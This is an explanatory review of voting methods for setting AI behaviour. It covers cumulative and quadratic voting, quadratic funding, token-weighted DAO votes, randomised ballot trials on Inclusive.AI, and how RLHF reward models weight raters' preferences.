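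The main estimate of cumulative voting's effect on turnout comes from *Election Systems and Voter Turnout* (Donovan, Bowler and Brockington, 2001), which compared cumulative elections with ordinary ones in similar settings and found turnout about five percentage points higher in the cumulative ones. Where turnout would otherwise be 20%, that would mean a quarter more voters.

Some of this difference may have come from the lawsuits. A town usually adopts cumulative voting because minority residents have organised, found lawyers and won or settled a case. The same organisation can bring people to the polls under any voting method. The first election after a case may also attract more press coverage and stronger candidates. Researchers can match towns by size, income and ethnic make-up, but it is much harder to find one where residents were equally well organised and did not sue.

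Comparing a town with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences between towns, such as income, but not the effect of changes that come with the lawsuit. A simple comparison between towns could also understate the improvement in turnout. People who have watched their candidates lose for decades may have stopped voting, so an adopting town might start with lower turnout than its neighbours.

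In a laboratory experiment, Casella, Guo and Jiang controlled the voting method and still found that cumulative voting raised the minority's turnout relative to the majority's. This makes a real effect on turnout more plausible, but it can't confirm the size of the effect in towns.

How well cumulative voting seems to win seats for minorities depends heavily on what it is compared with. IVN reports that studies have found cumulative voting an effective remedy, though a weaker one when minority voters split their votes. But a town that lost a voting-rights case had probably elected few or no minority candidates, so almost any remedy would look good next to its old elections. Comparing cumulative voting with districts is a harder test, and the result will often depend on where people live. Districts work well for a minority concentrated in one neighbourhood, while cumulative voting works better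 for one spread across town, if its members coordinate.

Company shareholders also use cumulative voting, and seven US states require it for electing boards. A company can weaken it by staggering directors' terms. If shareholders elect nine directors at once, anyone with more than 10% of the votes can be sure of a seat, but the threshold rises to 25% if only three seats come up each year. An organiser who splits one long list of AI principles into several short votes would raise the threshold for minorities in the same way.

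### Quadratic voting by legislators and judges

Quadratic voting has a much shorter record. In April 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used it to set their priorities among 107 possible bills. Each of the caucus's 41 members had 100 tokens. An equal-pay bill came first with 60 votes. The result guided the caucus, but each bill still had to pass the legislature.

No legislator spent all 100 tokens on one bill, whereas 40% of people with a quadratic ballot in the California survey put everything on a single proposition. The legislators may have understood the method better, but they also had 107 bills to choose from rather than four propositions, and probably cared about several.

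The total of 60 votes could have come from 12 members casting five votes each or from 30 members casting two each, so it does not show how broad the support was. An organiser who needs to know whether a proposal has wide support should also publish the number of people who voted for it. Legislators are also unusually well placed to trade votes, because they know one another, work together for years and negotiate as part of their job. The totals would look the same whether or not they had made deals.

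In Taiwan, judges used quadratic voting to choose among projects in the Presidential Hackathon, a government competition. Each judge had 99 points, one short of the 100 needed to cast ten votes for a single project. The most a judge could cast for one project was nine votes, which used 81 points. The remaining 18 were enough for four votes for a second project and one each for two others, so even a judge with one clear favourite had a reason to consider other projects.

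The organisers considered the vote a success because judges no longer followed one another's opinions as they had in earlier years. But the change could also have come from having different judges or projects, and a secret ballot with ordinary votes might have had the same effect. The vote selected competition winners, so it provides little evidence of how a panel would handle a dispute over values in which one side must lose.

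The German branch of the political party Volt used quadratic voting at a congress in Leipzig to rank topics for its manifesto. On education, most members cast two or three votes, while a minority cast five to seven. Giving each member one vote would have hidden that difference. However, the members already belonged to the same party, and the ballot produced a list of priorities that could include every topic. Brazil's Gramado city council has also used quadratic voting to set yearly priorities and to agree on tax amendments.

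All these groups chose to try quadratic voting, and most had technical help from people who wanted it to work. A developer that imposed it on users might see more confusion and more complaints from the losing side.

### Gitcoin and quadratic funding

Quadratic funding, in which a sponsor tops up donations to projects, has handled far more money than quadratic voting. The method adds up the square roots of all donations to a project and squares the sum. The sponsor then pays the difference between the result and the donations. A single donation of $100 gets no top-up, because the square of its square root is $100. A hundred donations of $1 bring the project's total to $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If the sponsor can't afford all the top-ups, each is reduced by the same proportion.

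The Gitcoin platform uses a version of this method and had distributed more than $60 million to over 3,000 open-source software projects by 2022. Its donors spend real money, can't vote against a project, and don't choose a single winner. Most importantly, a donor may own the project that receives the money.

This makes cheating directly profitable. Someone who donates $100 to their own project through one account gains nothing, but if they split it among 100 accounts, they get the $100 back and up to $9,900 more from the sponsor. Two project owners can also gain without fake accounts by each giving half their donation to the other's project, just as allies gain by trading quadratic votes.

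Gitcoin has responded to fake accounts and coordinated donations by checking donors' identities, excluding suspicious accounts and reducing the top-up when the same people repeatedly support the same projects. The number of accounts it excludes is an unreliable measure of fraud, because careful cheats escape detection and some honest donors look suspicious.

A vote on AI behaviour with free credits offers no such direct payment, so ordinary participants would have less reason to cheat. A company whose product depended on the result might still find cheating worthwhile. Gitcoin's experience mainly shows that people will exploit square-root rules when enough money is at stake.

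### Votes weighted by tokens

Most DAOs weight each member's vote by the number of digital tokens they hold, so rich members can buy more weight. A vote on AI values could carry the same risk if its weights depended on wealth. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) find in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that mainstream AI developers have yet to adopt decentralised governance of the kind DAOs use.

*Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juodis and colleagues that found three networks built on the Ethereum blockchain (Arbitrum, Optimism and Polygon) markedly more centralised than Ethereum itself on every measure. One common measure is the Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of members who together control more than half of the votes, so a coefficient of 1 means one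 member can decide everything.

The usual proposal for spreading power is to weight each member's vote by the square root of the number of tokens they hold. The table shows the effect on an invented group of five.

| Tokens held | Share of votes, one per token | Share of votes, square-root weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 40% |
| 36 | 22% | 24% |
| 16 | 10% | 16% |
| 9 | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 2% | 8% |

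With one vote per token, the largest holder decides every question alone, so the other four have no practical reason to vote. With square-root weights, the largest holder needs an ally, so the Nakamoto coefficient rises from 1 to 2. Kovalchuk and colleagues prove that this weighting always lowers the largest holder's share of the vote and raises the smallest holder's. They also give a formula for the number of tokens below which a member's share rises. In this group it is about 44, so even the second-largest holder benefits.

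These proofs assume that each member has one account. If the largest holder split the 100 tokens equally among six accounts, their share would return to about 62%. Kovalchuk and colleagues claim that one version of the method, in which members can put their full weight on every proposal they support, is not vulnerable to fake accounts. This seems mistaken, because splitting the tokens would also increase the holder's weight on each proposal.

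Evidence that square-root weights would improve a working DAO is weak. Kovalchuk and colleagues cite simulations by Lei and colleagues in which such weights increased turnout and reduced concentration, but also an analysis by Tamai and Kasahara in which the weights made collusion easier. Bennett and colleagues' recount of real DAO proposals suggests that fake accounts could cancel the benefit. Higher turnout would not necessarily spread power. If all four smaller holders in the example began voting under the one-vote-per-token rule, turnout would rise from 20% to 100% and every result would stay the same.

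### Comparing rules for Optimism's grants

Optimism also runs a grant programme in which voters have equal power. It has paid more than $100 million to software projects that had already proved useful and has reserved another $1.3 billion. Selected voters each divide the same number of tokens among the projects, and a counting rule turns their ballots into payments. Optimism used a different rule in each of the first four rounds, but the aims also differed, so the results can't show which rule was best.

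*A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) compares the four rules with a fifth that it recommends.

| Rule | How it sets a project's share of the money |
|---|---|
| Quadratic (round 1) | Adds the square roots of the tokens each voter gives it |
| Mean (round 2) | Adds the tokens themselves |
| Median with a quorum (round 3) | Takes the median amount among its supporters, if it has enough support |
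| Capped median (round 4) | Takes the median amount, with an upper limit and a minimum |
| Majoritarian phantoms (proposed) | Takes the median of the real votes and a set of artificial ones |

The mean rule rewards exaggeration. Suppose one voter wants project A to get 75% of the money and project B 25%, while another wants B to get everything. The mean gives A 37.5%. If the first voter claims to want 100% for A, A's share rises to 50%, which is closer to the 75% that voter wants.

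Medians are harder to manipulate, because raising a vote that is already above the median doesn't change the median. But the medians for different projects may not add up to 100%. The proposed rule solves this by adding artificial votes, called phantoms, to every project. All the phantoms start at zero, and the rule raises them one after another until the medians add up to 100%. In the example with two voters, A and B then get 50% each, whether the first voter is honest or claims to want 100% for A.

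To test resistance to manipulation, Briman and colleagues used a simplified version of the real ballots from round 4, in which 108 voters had divided 8 million tokens among 229 projects. They calculated how many tokens a briber would have to redirect, or how many voters someone would have to remove, to raise a project's funding by a given amount. Both numbers were highest under the proposed rule. Using artificial ballots, they repeated these tests and also tested the effect of adding voters. All the manipulation was simulated, and voters had no chance to change their ballots in response to the new rule.

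The accuracy test used only artificial ballots, from 145 simulated voters. Each ballot was half a shared view of the projects' value and half random. The quadratic and mean rules came closer to the shared view than the proposed rule did. Rules that are easy to manipulate can therefore be more accurate when nobody manipulates them, so the best choice depends partly on how honest an organiser expects voters to be. The proposed rule's advantages over the two median rules in accuracy and fairness were often small and not statistically significant.

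Briman and colleagues also compared how far each result was from the voters' ballots, adding up the differences across all projects and voters. The proposed rule always minimises this total, which it does by favouring majorities. If two voters want all the money to go to A and a third wants it all to go to B, B gets nothing, whereas the mean rule would give B a third. Another phantom rule, independent markets, guarantees such a minority its share and also gives voters no reason to exaggerate when there are more than two projects. Briman and colleagues left it out of their simulations because they were looking for the rule that best matched voters' ballots overall, and Optimism wanted its grants to reflect majority opinion.

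## Randomised trials of voting methods on AI behaviour

A randomised trial assigns participants to voting methods at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. Only two published trials appear to have randomly varied the ballot in a vote on AI behaviour. Sharma and colleagues ran both on the Inclusive.AI platform, one about gender stereotypes in generated images and the other about how a chatbot should describe political videos.

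### Two ballots and two ways of sharing out tokens

Both trials had the same four conditions. Half of the participants used a quadratic ballot and half used a cumulative one. With each ballot, some people voted in a group where everyone had the same number of tokens, and the rest in a group where 20% of the members held 80% of the tokens. The researchers call the cumulative ballot "ranked" or "weighted" voting, although participants did not rank the options.

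Under the unequal split, each member of the favoured fifth has 16 times as many tokens as anyone else. On a cumulative ballot, the favoured fifth casts 80% of the votes. On a quadratic ballot, 16 times the tokens give only four times the votes, so the favoured fifth casts 50% if everyone divides their tokens in the same way.

The extra tokens stood for the influence of early adopters, not for expertise or a greater stake, so the trials don't test how people react to weights based on either.

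Participants discussed the topic first with a chatbot and then with one another. Afterwards, they voted among four options and rated the process in a questionnaire.

### Votes on the image generator

The image trial had 177 participants, who each received $40. The first round involved 102 people from countries in the Global South, such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria. The second involved 75 blind people in the United States. Participants voted on the four product features described earlier for the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". The table shows the average percentage of tokens they gave to each option.

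| Group | People | Leave model as it is | Use information about user | Track preferences | Add flags or tags | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Global South** | | | | | | |
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 26 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 26 | 10 |
| Quadratic, unequal tokens | 24 | 9 | 15 | 34 | 26 | 16 |
| Cumulative, equal tokens | 27 | 15 | 25 | 32 | 21 | 7 |
| Cumulative, unequal tokens | 25 | 11 | 28 | 30 | 23 | 7 |
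| **Blind users** | | | | | | |
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 20 | 12 | 21 | 28 | 33 | 6 |
| Quadratic, unequal tokens | 19 | 11 | 21 | 32 | 34 | 2 |
| Cumulative, equal tokens | 18 | 5 | 18 | 36 | 41 | 0 |
| Cumulative, unequal tokens | 18 | 11 | 28 | 38 | 22 | 1 |

In the first round, tracking preferences had the largest average share in all four groups. In the second, adding flags or tags led in three of the four groups. Leaving the model unchanged came last in seven of the eight groups, so most people seem to have wanted some change whichever ballot they used.

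The researchers tested whether the four shares, taken together, differed between the two ballots by more than chance would explain. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the ballot had no effect, was 0.02 in the first round and 0.37 in the second. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The split of tokens had no significant effect in either round, with p-values of 0.63 and 0.40. Four tests like these have an almost one-in-five chance of producing at least one significant result by luck.

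The first-round difference was mainly in support for using additional information about the user, which received 15% of tokens on quadratic ballots and 27% on cumulative ones. The published means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 18 percentage points for this gap. In the second round, among blind users, the option's share was only 2 points lower on quadratic ballots, with an interval from 10 points lower to 6 points higher. This does not confirm the first-round effect, but a smaller effect remains possible.

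The first-round result is no longer significant (p = 0.11) when the analysis allows the effect of the ballot to depend on how tokens were split. This weakens the result less than it seems to, because with the coding that the researchers describe, the new test compares the ballots only among people with unequal tokens, about half of the round's participants. There was also no sign that the ballot's effect depended on the split (p = 0.93), so the simpler analysis is reasonable.

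A more serious problem is that each condition had its own discussion forum. People in the same forum probably influenced one another, but the tests treat them as independent. One persuasive person who worried about privacy could have turned a whole group against using personal information. The two quadratic groups in the first round gave this option the two lowest shares, but with only four forums, that would happen by chance one time in six.

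The shares also add up to less than 100% in most groups, and the paper does not explain why. Some people may have left tokens unused or not voted at all. In the first round, the missing share averaged 13% on quadratic ballots and 7% on cumulative ones. The other options together therefore gained only about half the support that using personal information lost.

For blind users, Sharma and colleagues report that the split of tokens significantly affected the vote, but the p-value was 0.08. The difference comes mostly from two groups of 18 people who used cumulative ballots. Flags and tags received 41% of tokens in the group with equal tokens and 22% in the group with unequal tokens. There is no obvious reason why holding more or fewer tokens would make people want tags less. The test of whether the split mattered more under one ballot than the other was also not significant (p = 0.22).

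### Ratings of fairness and democracy

Participants also rated the process on five-point scales. Many of the ratings used categories from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that measures how democratic countries are. The table shows the differences in average ratings between people with quadratic ballots and people with cumulative ballots.

| Rating | Difference under quadratic voting | p-value |
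|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the voting method | +0.39 | 0.037 |
| Political equality | +0.26 | 0.058 |
| Liberal democracy | −0.21 | 0.059 |
| Participatory democracy | −0.22 | 0.044 |
| Civil liberties | −0.20 | 0.022 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | −0.21 | 0.081 |

People with quadratic ballots found the method fairer, but they gave the process lower ratings in four categories of democracy. The evidence for both findings is about equally weak. *Inclusive.AI*, an early report on the image trial by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, lists 23 ratings. If the ballot made no difference, about one of them would still be significant by chance. Four were significant, but none passes the stricter threshold of about 0.002 that corrects for the number of tests.

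Some of the categories are also a poor fit for a ballot. The questionnaire that Sharma and colleagues used in the video trial measures liberal democracy partly by asking whether AI models will operate without interference from their developers. It measures political equality partly by asking whether wealthy people have more political influence than ordinary citizens. It is hard to see why what a voter must give up to cast a second vote would change anyone's answer to either question.

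The split of tokens had clearer effects. People with equal tokens rated electoral democracy 0.28 points higher (p = 0.001). In the questionnaire from the video trial, this category covers whether the vote was free and fair and whether all users had the right to vote. People with equal tokens also agreed less, by almost a full point, that the distribution of voting power could lead to unexpected outcomes (p < 0.001). Both results pass the stricter threshold. People who received few tokens made up four-fifths of each unequal group, so they may also have been most of those who disliked the unequal split, but the paper reports only averages for whole groups.

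Quadratic voting and equal tokens also seemed to work well together. Quadratic voting increased people's sense that the method was a meaningful way to include their voice by 0.62 points more when tokens were equal than when they were not (p = 0.003), which narrowly misses the stricter threshold.

A few results are impossible to interpret without knowing exactly what people rated. The paper says that both quadratic voting and equal tokens made people more likely to find the process good at maintaining order, but the reported differences are −0.33 and −0.31, which would normally mean less likely. It also says that equal tokens made the process seem more decisive, with a difference of −0.43. People in the video trial rated whether the process was *indecisive*, and if the image trial used the same wording, a negative number would fit the claim. This wouldn't explain the results for maintaining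 order, because the video trial's questionnaire used positive wording for that item. Sharma and colleagues have made the data from the image trial available, so other researchers may be able to settle this.

### Votes on political videos

For the video trial, Sharma and colleagues recruited 114 Americans online and paid them $30 each. The topic was a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate and ChatGPT's description of it. Some participants complained that the description left out how heated the argument was, and others wanted it to include a fact-check of the candidates.

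The researchers used a pilot with 20 people to revise the options. The first versions came from the research literature and included an "Advanced Modality Integration Technique", which the researchers replaced with plainer wording. In the main trial, people had 48 hours to vote. The table shows the average percentage of tokens for each option and the average satisfaction score out of five.

| Group | People | Keep model | More specific facts | User feedback loop | Analyse emotions | Satisfaction |
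|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 29 | 8 | 43 | 15 | 26 | 3.89 |
| Quadratic, unequal tokens | 30 | 12 | 33 | 22 | 31 | 4.17 |
| Cumulative, equal tokens | 27 | 12 | 39 | 19 | 29 | 3.96 |
| Cumulative, unequal tokens | 28 | 14 | 40 | 19 | 24 | 3.93 |

More specific facts had the largest average share in every group, and keeping the model had the smallest. Facts averaged 38% on quadratic ballots and 40% on cumulative ones. According to the paper's abstract, voting methods significantly influence outcomes, but the results include no test of whether the type of ballot changed how people divided their tokens. The results section describes the preference for facts as stable across both ballots.

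Political affiliation may have mattered as much as the ballot. Republicans gave less support than Democrats to more specific facts (p = 0.084) and more support to the feedback loop (p = 0.054), though neither difference was significant. The trial had only about 25 Republicans, roughly six per group, so a few more in one group could shift its averages.

Satisfaction scores were lowest for quadratic voting with equal tokens and highest for quadratic voting with unequal tokens. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the conclusion that quadratic voting works best with equal tokens. But the gap of 0.28 points could easily be due to chance. If individual scores varied as much as similar ratings in the image trial, the gap would be only about 1.3 times its standard error, and researchers usually look for about two. One participant liked the square-root rule because it reduced the advantage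 of people with more tokens, which might help explain why the unequal split did not make people less satisfied.

The researchers also report regressions in which quadratic voting raised people's trust in the process by 0.48 points (p = 0.013) and equal tokens raised it by 0.40 (p = 0.038). In a further regression, the effect of quadratic voting was 1.15 points larger when tokens were equal (p = 0.002). Together, these estimates imply that the group with quadratic ballots and equal tokens scored about a point higher than the other three groups, which had similar scores.

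Sharma and colleagues say the regression confirms that quadratic voting and equal tokens reduced concerns about unexpected outcomes, but whether it does depends on the wording of one questionnaire item. In the published paper, the item is worded to say that the distribution of voting power "would not result in unexpected outcome", so a higher score means less concern, which supports the claim. In the questionnaire attached to the preprint, the wording is that the distribution "can result in unexpected outcomes". If participants saw the preprint's wording and the researchers did not reverse the scores, the group with quadratic ballots and equal tokens was the most concerned.

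According to the abstract, quadratic voting also strengthened perceptions of liberal democracy and political equality. But the regression results for political equality concern the token split. People with equal tokens rated political equality 0.81 points higher (p < 0.001). In the image trial, people with quadratic ballots rated liberal democracy slightly lower than people with cumulative ballots did.

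### Average shares and actual winners

The tables in both papers give the average share of tokens per person, not the result of the vote. This average counts everyone equally, even in groups where a few people hold most of the tokens.

Suppose 20 people vote under the unequal split. Four people have 16 tokens each and put them all on more specific facts. The other 16 have one token each and put it on analysing emotions. The average shares are 20% for facts and 80% for emotions, but on a cumulative ballot facts win by 64 votes to 16. On a quadratic ballot, each of the four casts four votes and each of the others casts one, so the two options tie at 16.

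In the video trial, facts had an average share less than two percentage points above emotions in the group with quadratic ballots and unequal tokens, too small a lead to determine which option won. If the six or so people with the most tokens preferred emotions, emotions probably won.

For the same reason, the averages can't show how much power the favoured fifth had. Sharma and colleagues conclude that early adopters influenced the outcome because the gap between emotions and the feedback loop was smaller in the groups with unequal tokens, at 9 points instead of 11 on quadratic ballots and 5 instead of 10 on cumulative ones. But early adopters made up a fifth of each group, and the average gave them only a fifth of the weight. Differences this small could also be due to chance in groups of about 30.

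Average token shares can also misrepresent a quadratic vote when everyone has the same number of tokens. A person who puts 64 tokens on one option and 36 on another casts eight votes for the first and six for the second, so the option with 64% of the tokens gets only 57% of the votes. Readers would need the final vote totals as well as the average shares to compare the winners under each method.

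### Questions the trials leave open

Neither trial included one-person-one-vote. The researchers explain that adding conditions such as single-choice voting would have required a much larger sample. This is reasonable, but it means the trials can't show whether quadratic voting is better than the method most organisers would otherwise use. Both the image paper and the video preprint nevertheless discuss quadratic voting as a way to protect minorities, and say that it gave marginalised voices significantly more influence than one-person-one-vote would have. However, the participants in the video trial were American internet users in general. In the image trial, everyone belonged to an underserved group, so there was no outside majority for them to outvote.

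Both trials also had only one question, so people couldn't gain influence on it by giving up influence on other questions. The trials could measure how strongly each person preferred one option to another, but not whether one person cared more about the decision than someone else did.

The trials did not measure accuracy in either sense. The researchers did not check which features would reduce stereotypes or make video descriptions more useful, or measure how much each participant would gain or lose from each option. They could have built a version of the model for each option, shown participants the results and compared their ratings with the outcome of the vote.

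Participants had little reason to manipulate the vote. They received the same payment whatever the result, and no company was campaigning for a particular option. The token shares suggest that they treated the ballot more like a rating scale than a contest. In the first round of the image trial, the option of tracking preferences received an average of 32% of tokens in the group with cumulative ballots and equal tokens. If everyone had put all their tokens on one option, the standard deviation of this share across participants would have been about 47 percentage points, but it was only 20. On quadratic ballots with equal tokens, it was 21. Participants spread their tokens even on the cumulative ballot, where someone who only wants to win would usually back a single option.

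The results may also be a poor guide to participation in an ordinary consultation. People paid $30 or $40 for a study have a reason to finish it, even if they find the ballot tiring. The researchers recruited many participants in the image trial through their own contacts and social media. Those participants rated the experience 6.2 out of 7 on average for being enjoyable or meaningful, but that score could reflect the discussion, the payment or interest in AI as much as the vote.

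Larger trials could answer some of these questions. Comparing two ballots with about 50 people each, as in the first round, gives a good chance of detecting a difference of around 11 percentage points in an option's share, but not one of three or four points. Detecting a difference half as large requires about four times as many people. If participants discuss the options first, researchers also need many separate discussion groups for each ballot, because people in the same group influence one another and adding more people to a few groups doesn't fix that.

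### Early summaries and later numbers

According to the abstract of the early report on the image trial, different voting configurations led to different winning options. The report's analysis gives less support to the idea that the ballots caused this, and small groups can easily have different winners even with the same ballot. When the researchers included the interaction between the ballot and the token split, they found no significant effects on allocations among participants from the Global South, though they suspected that a larger sample might show one.

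Discrepancies between the early report and the published paper also make small details less reliable. The number of participants fell from 183 in the early report to 177 in the published paper, but the average satisfaction scores are identical to two decimal places. The age and sex percentages are also identical, and they fit a group of 184. This suggests that the team did not recalculate everything after changing the sample. The p-value for political equality changed from 0.068 to 0.058, although the estimated effect stayed the same.

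OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarised the image trial two years before the paper came out. According to the summary, people see voting methods as fairer and more democratic when the methods let them show strength of feeling and give everyone an equal say. The trial supports the claim about equal say better than the one about strength of feeling. People rated some aspects of the process higher when they had equal tokens. But both ballots let them show strength of feeling, so the trial couldn't test whether they would have preferred a method that did not. Quadratic voting scored higher than the other ballot on fairness and lower on several democracy ratings.

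OpenAI funded the research team as one of ten in its grant programme. According to Penn State's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*, the project also included collaborators from OpenAI, although the paper lists only university affiliations. The findings may still be right, but an independent team should repeat the trial before a developer relies on them.

### Other comparisons from 2026

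There is still little research in this area. Allen and colleagues say that work on using DAOs to govern AI models is limited, and give Inclusive.AI as their example. Other recent studies compare principles or counting rules but do not randomly assign people to different ballots.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) reports two surveys. In the first, 51 people compared two AI constitutions produced by different algorithms. In the second, 50 others judged individual principles from those constitutions. The study varied the text that people evaluated, but not the way they expressed their views.

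*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) compares rules for deciding which options a society should accept, such as which responses a chatbot may give. Each person says which options they find acceptable and how much they like each one. The simplest rule accepts every option that enough people approve of. Another lets a minority block an option if all its members disapprove of it and agree that enough other options are better.

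For example, suppose 100 people consider ten possible responses, and 65 approve of one that insults a religious group. A rule that requires 50% approval would allow it. Under the blocking rule, the other 35 can stop it without extra votes or a budget if they all disapprove of it and all prefer the same seven responses to it.

Dong and colleagues applied such rules to five datasets, including one on the ethics of AI. Rules that failed to protect minorities in theory also failed in the data. But as with the recounts of budgeting ballots, people might have answered differently if they had known the rule. For example, they might have falsely disapproved of a mediocre response to help block it.

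## How AI development already weights people's preferences

Few researchers have compared ways of voting on AI behaviour, but developers combine people's preferences whenever they train a chatbot on human feedback. Some people end up with more influence than others, often without anyone deciding that they should. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) describe training formulas as implicit voting rules, even when their designers mean to stay neutral.

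### How raters' choices become scores

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has four steps:

1. A chatbot writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater picks the better one.
3. The developer fits a reward model, a second AI model that gives every answer a score, to a large number of these choices.
4. The developer trains the chatbot to write answers that get high scores.

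The counting happens when the developer fits the reward model. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores of answers A and B to the chance that a rater prefers A:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater chooses A is 50%. If A's score is 1.1 higher, the chance is 75%. The developer looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes this calculation as a sum with one equally weighted term for each comparison. People who supply more comparisons therefore have more influence.

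Suppose two raters prefer long answers and make 100 comparisons each, while eight prefer short answers and make 20 each. Long answers win 200 comparisons to 160, so they get higher scores, although eight of the ten raters prefer short ones. The developer could correct this by dividing the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons its rater made.

Giving each annotator equal weight doesn't always change the results much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculates some of its averages twice, once counting every case equally and once counting every annotator equally. The two versions differ by less than one point in each category, so either no annotator dominated that dataset or the most active annotators resembled the rest.

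Whoever chooses which answers raters compare can also influence the result without changing anyone's opinion. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. In the earlier example about medication, majorities of 2 to 1 preferred a full answer to a brief one, a brief answer to a referral, and a referral to a full answer. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the three answers get the same score. If they compare the full and brief answers ten times as often as either of the other pairs, the full answer scores highest. If they compare the brief answer and the referral most often, the brief answer scores highest.

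### Preference training as a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the standard way of fitting a model to people's preferences ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count, a voting method in which each voter gives an answer one point for every answer they rank below it. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs of answers drawn at random.

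An example from Conitzer and colleagues shows why this matters. Suppose 23 raters rank three answers as follows.

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under a Borda count, C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. If everyone instead votes only for their favourite, B wins with nine votes. If the organiser then eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its votes, A beats B by 12 to 11. Preference training on these raters' comparisons would favour C, the answer that the fewest people rank first. That may be a reasonable compromise, since only four people rank C last, but the developer would have chosen it without discussing the alternatives.

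A Borda count also rewards strategic voting. If two of the nine people who rank B first pretend to prefer A to C, C loses two points and B wins by 24 to 23. In preference training, they would do this by choosing A whenever they compared it with C.

Near-duplicate answers can also change the result. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a chatbot may often produce two very similar answers. Suppose 55 of 100 people prefer X to Y, and the developer adds a slightly worse copy of Y. The 55 rank X first, Y second and the copy last, while the other 45 rank Y first, the copy second and X last. If a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none, Y wins by 145 points to 110, although a majority still prefers X.

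### Strong preferences and hidden groups

With only two answers, a Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote, so it ignores how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. After the developer trains the chatbot on users' choices, it mentions the grant less often.

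Suppose 80 students each lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20 each gain 20 units. Including the grant adds 400 units in total and loses only 80, but 80 of the 100 students would choose the answer that leaves it out. A different formula can't reliably fix this, because the 20 students would make the same choices if they gained only half a unit each. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always find the answer with the highest average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has.

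*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies how far a trained model's average benefit to people can fall below the best possible average. For standard preference training, the ratio of the best possible average to the actual one has no upper limit if the pairs of answers people compare are not drawn independently at random. NLHF, an alternative training method, has the best guarantee possible in the paper's model. Some groups can still do badly when the average benefit is high.

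Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that raters disagree or have used different criteria. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without including that information in the reward model's input. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One version of their method did so for 13% when the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its range. It was slightly worse than the standard model at recognising helpful answers to ordinary prompts, at 66% compared with 68%.

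Using the low end of the range works a little like a veto, because an answer that some raters strongly dislike gets a low score even if most raters like it. This protects a minority that objects to an answer, but it would not help the low-income students, who want the chatbot to include something that most users would rather skip.

### Raters who disagree

When several people rate the same answer, the developer has to decide how to handle their disagreements. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested five approaches in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. Each answer had about three raters, who disagreed 85% of the time.

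The researchers used the toxicity ratings to train seven language models, then had OpenAI's model GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the trained models' answers. The table shows the average change compared with models without this training.

| Treatment of ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Use the average | −0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | −0.158 |
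| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that suppressing it weakens training.

Averaging the ratings removes any record of who disagreed, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. It also reduced toxicity about 57% more than using one rater's rating, although both approaches give the model one rating per answer. A simpler explanation may therefore be that much of the benefit comes from using everyone's opinion, whether or not the disagreement is recorded.

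The amount of training data may also have mattered. Keeping only the answers everyone agreed on would discard about 85% of them, which could explain why this approach did so badly. Majority voting may lose data too, because three people who give ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have no majority. The main paper does not report how many examples each approach left for training.

A lower toxicity score doesn't show that a model represents people's values better. GPT-4o-mini's toxicity scores matched human experts' judgements 85% of the time, but a chatbot can be polite to everyone and still ignore what a minority wants. People also disagree about what is toxic, and men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did.

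How ratings were combined affected the models more than who gave them. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, while keeping every rating lowered the score by 0.084 more than majority voting did. A five-point scale, which let raters show how strongly they felt, reduced toxicity about 22% more than a two-level version of the same ratings.

### Weights for a food-donation service

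Developers can also set weights openly. *WeBuildAI*, by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, describes how people involved in a food charity helped design an algorithm and discussed how much each group's opinion should count. The charity, 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organisations that can use it, and volunteers deliver it. Staff had done the matching by hand, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would be fairer but could mean longer drives for volunteers.

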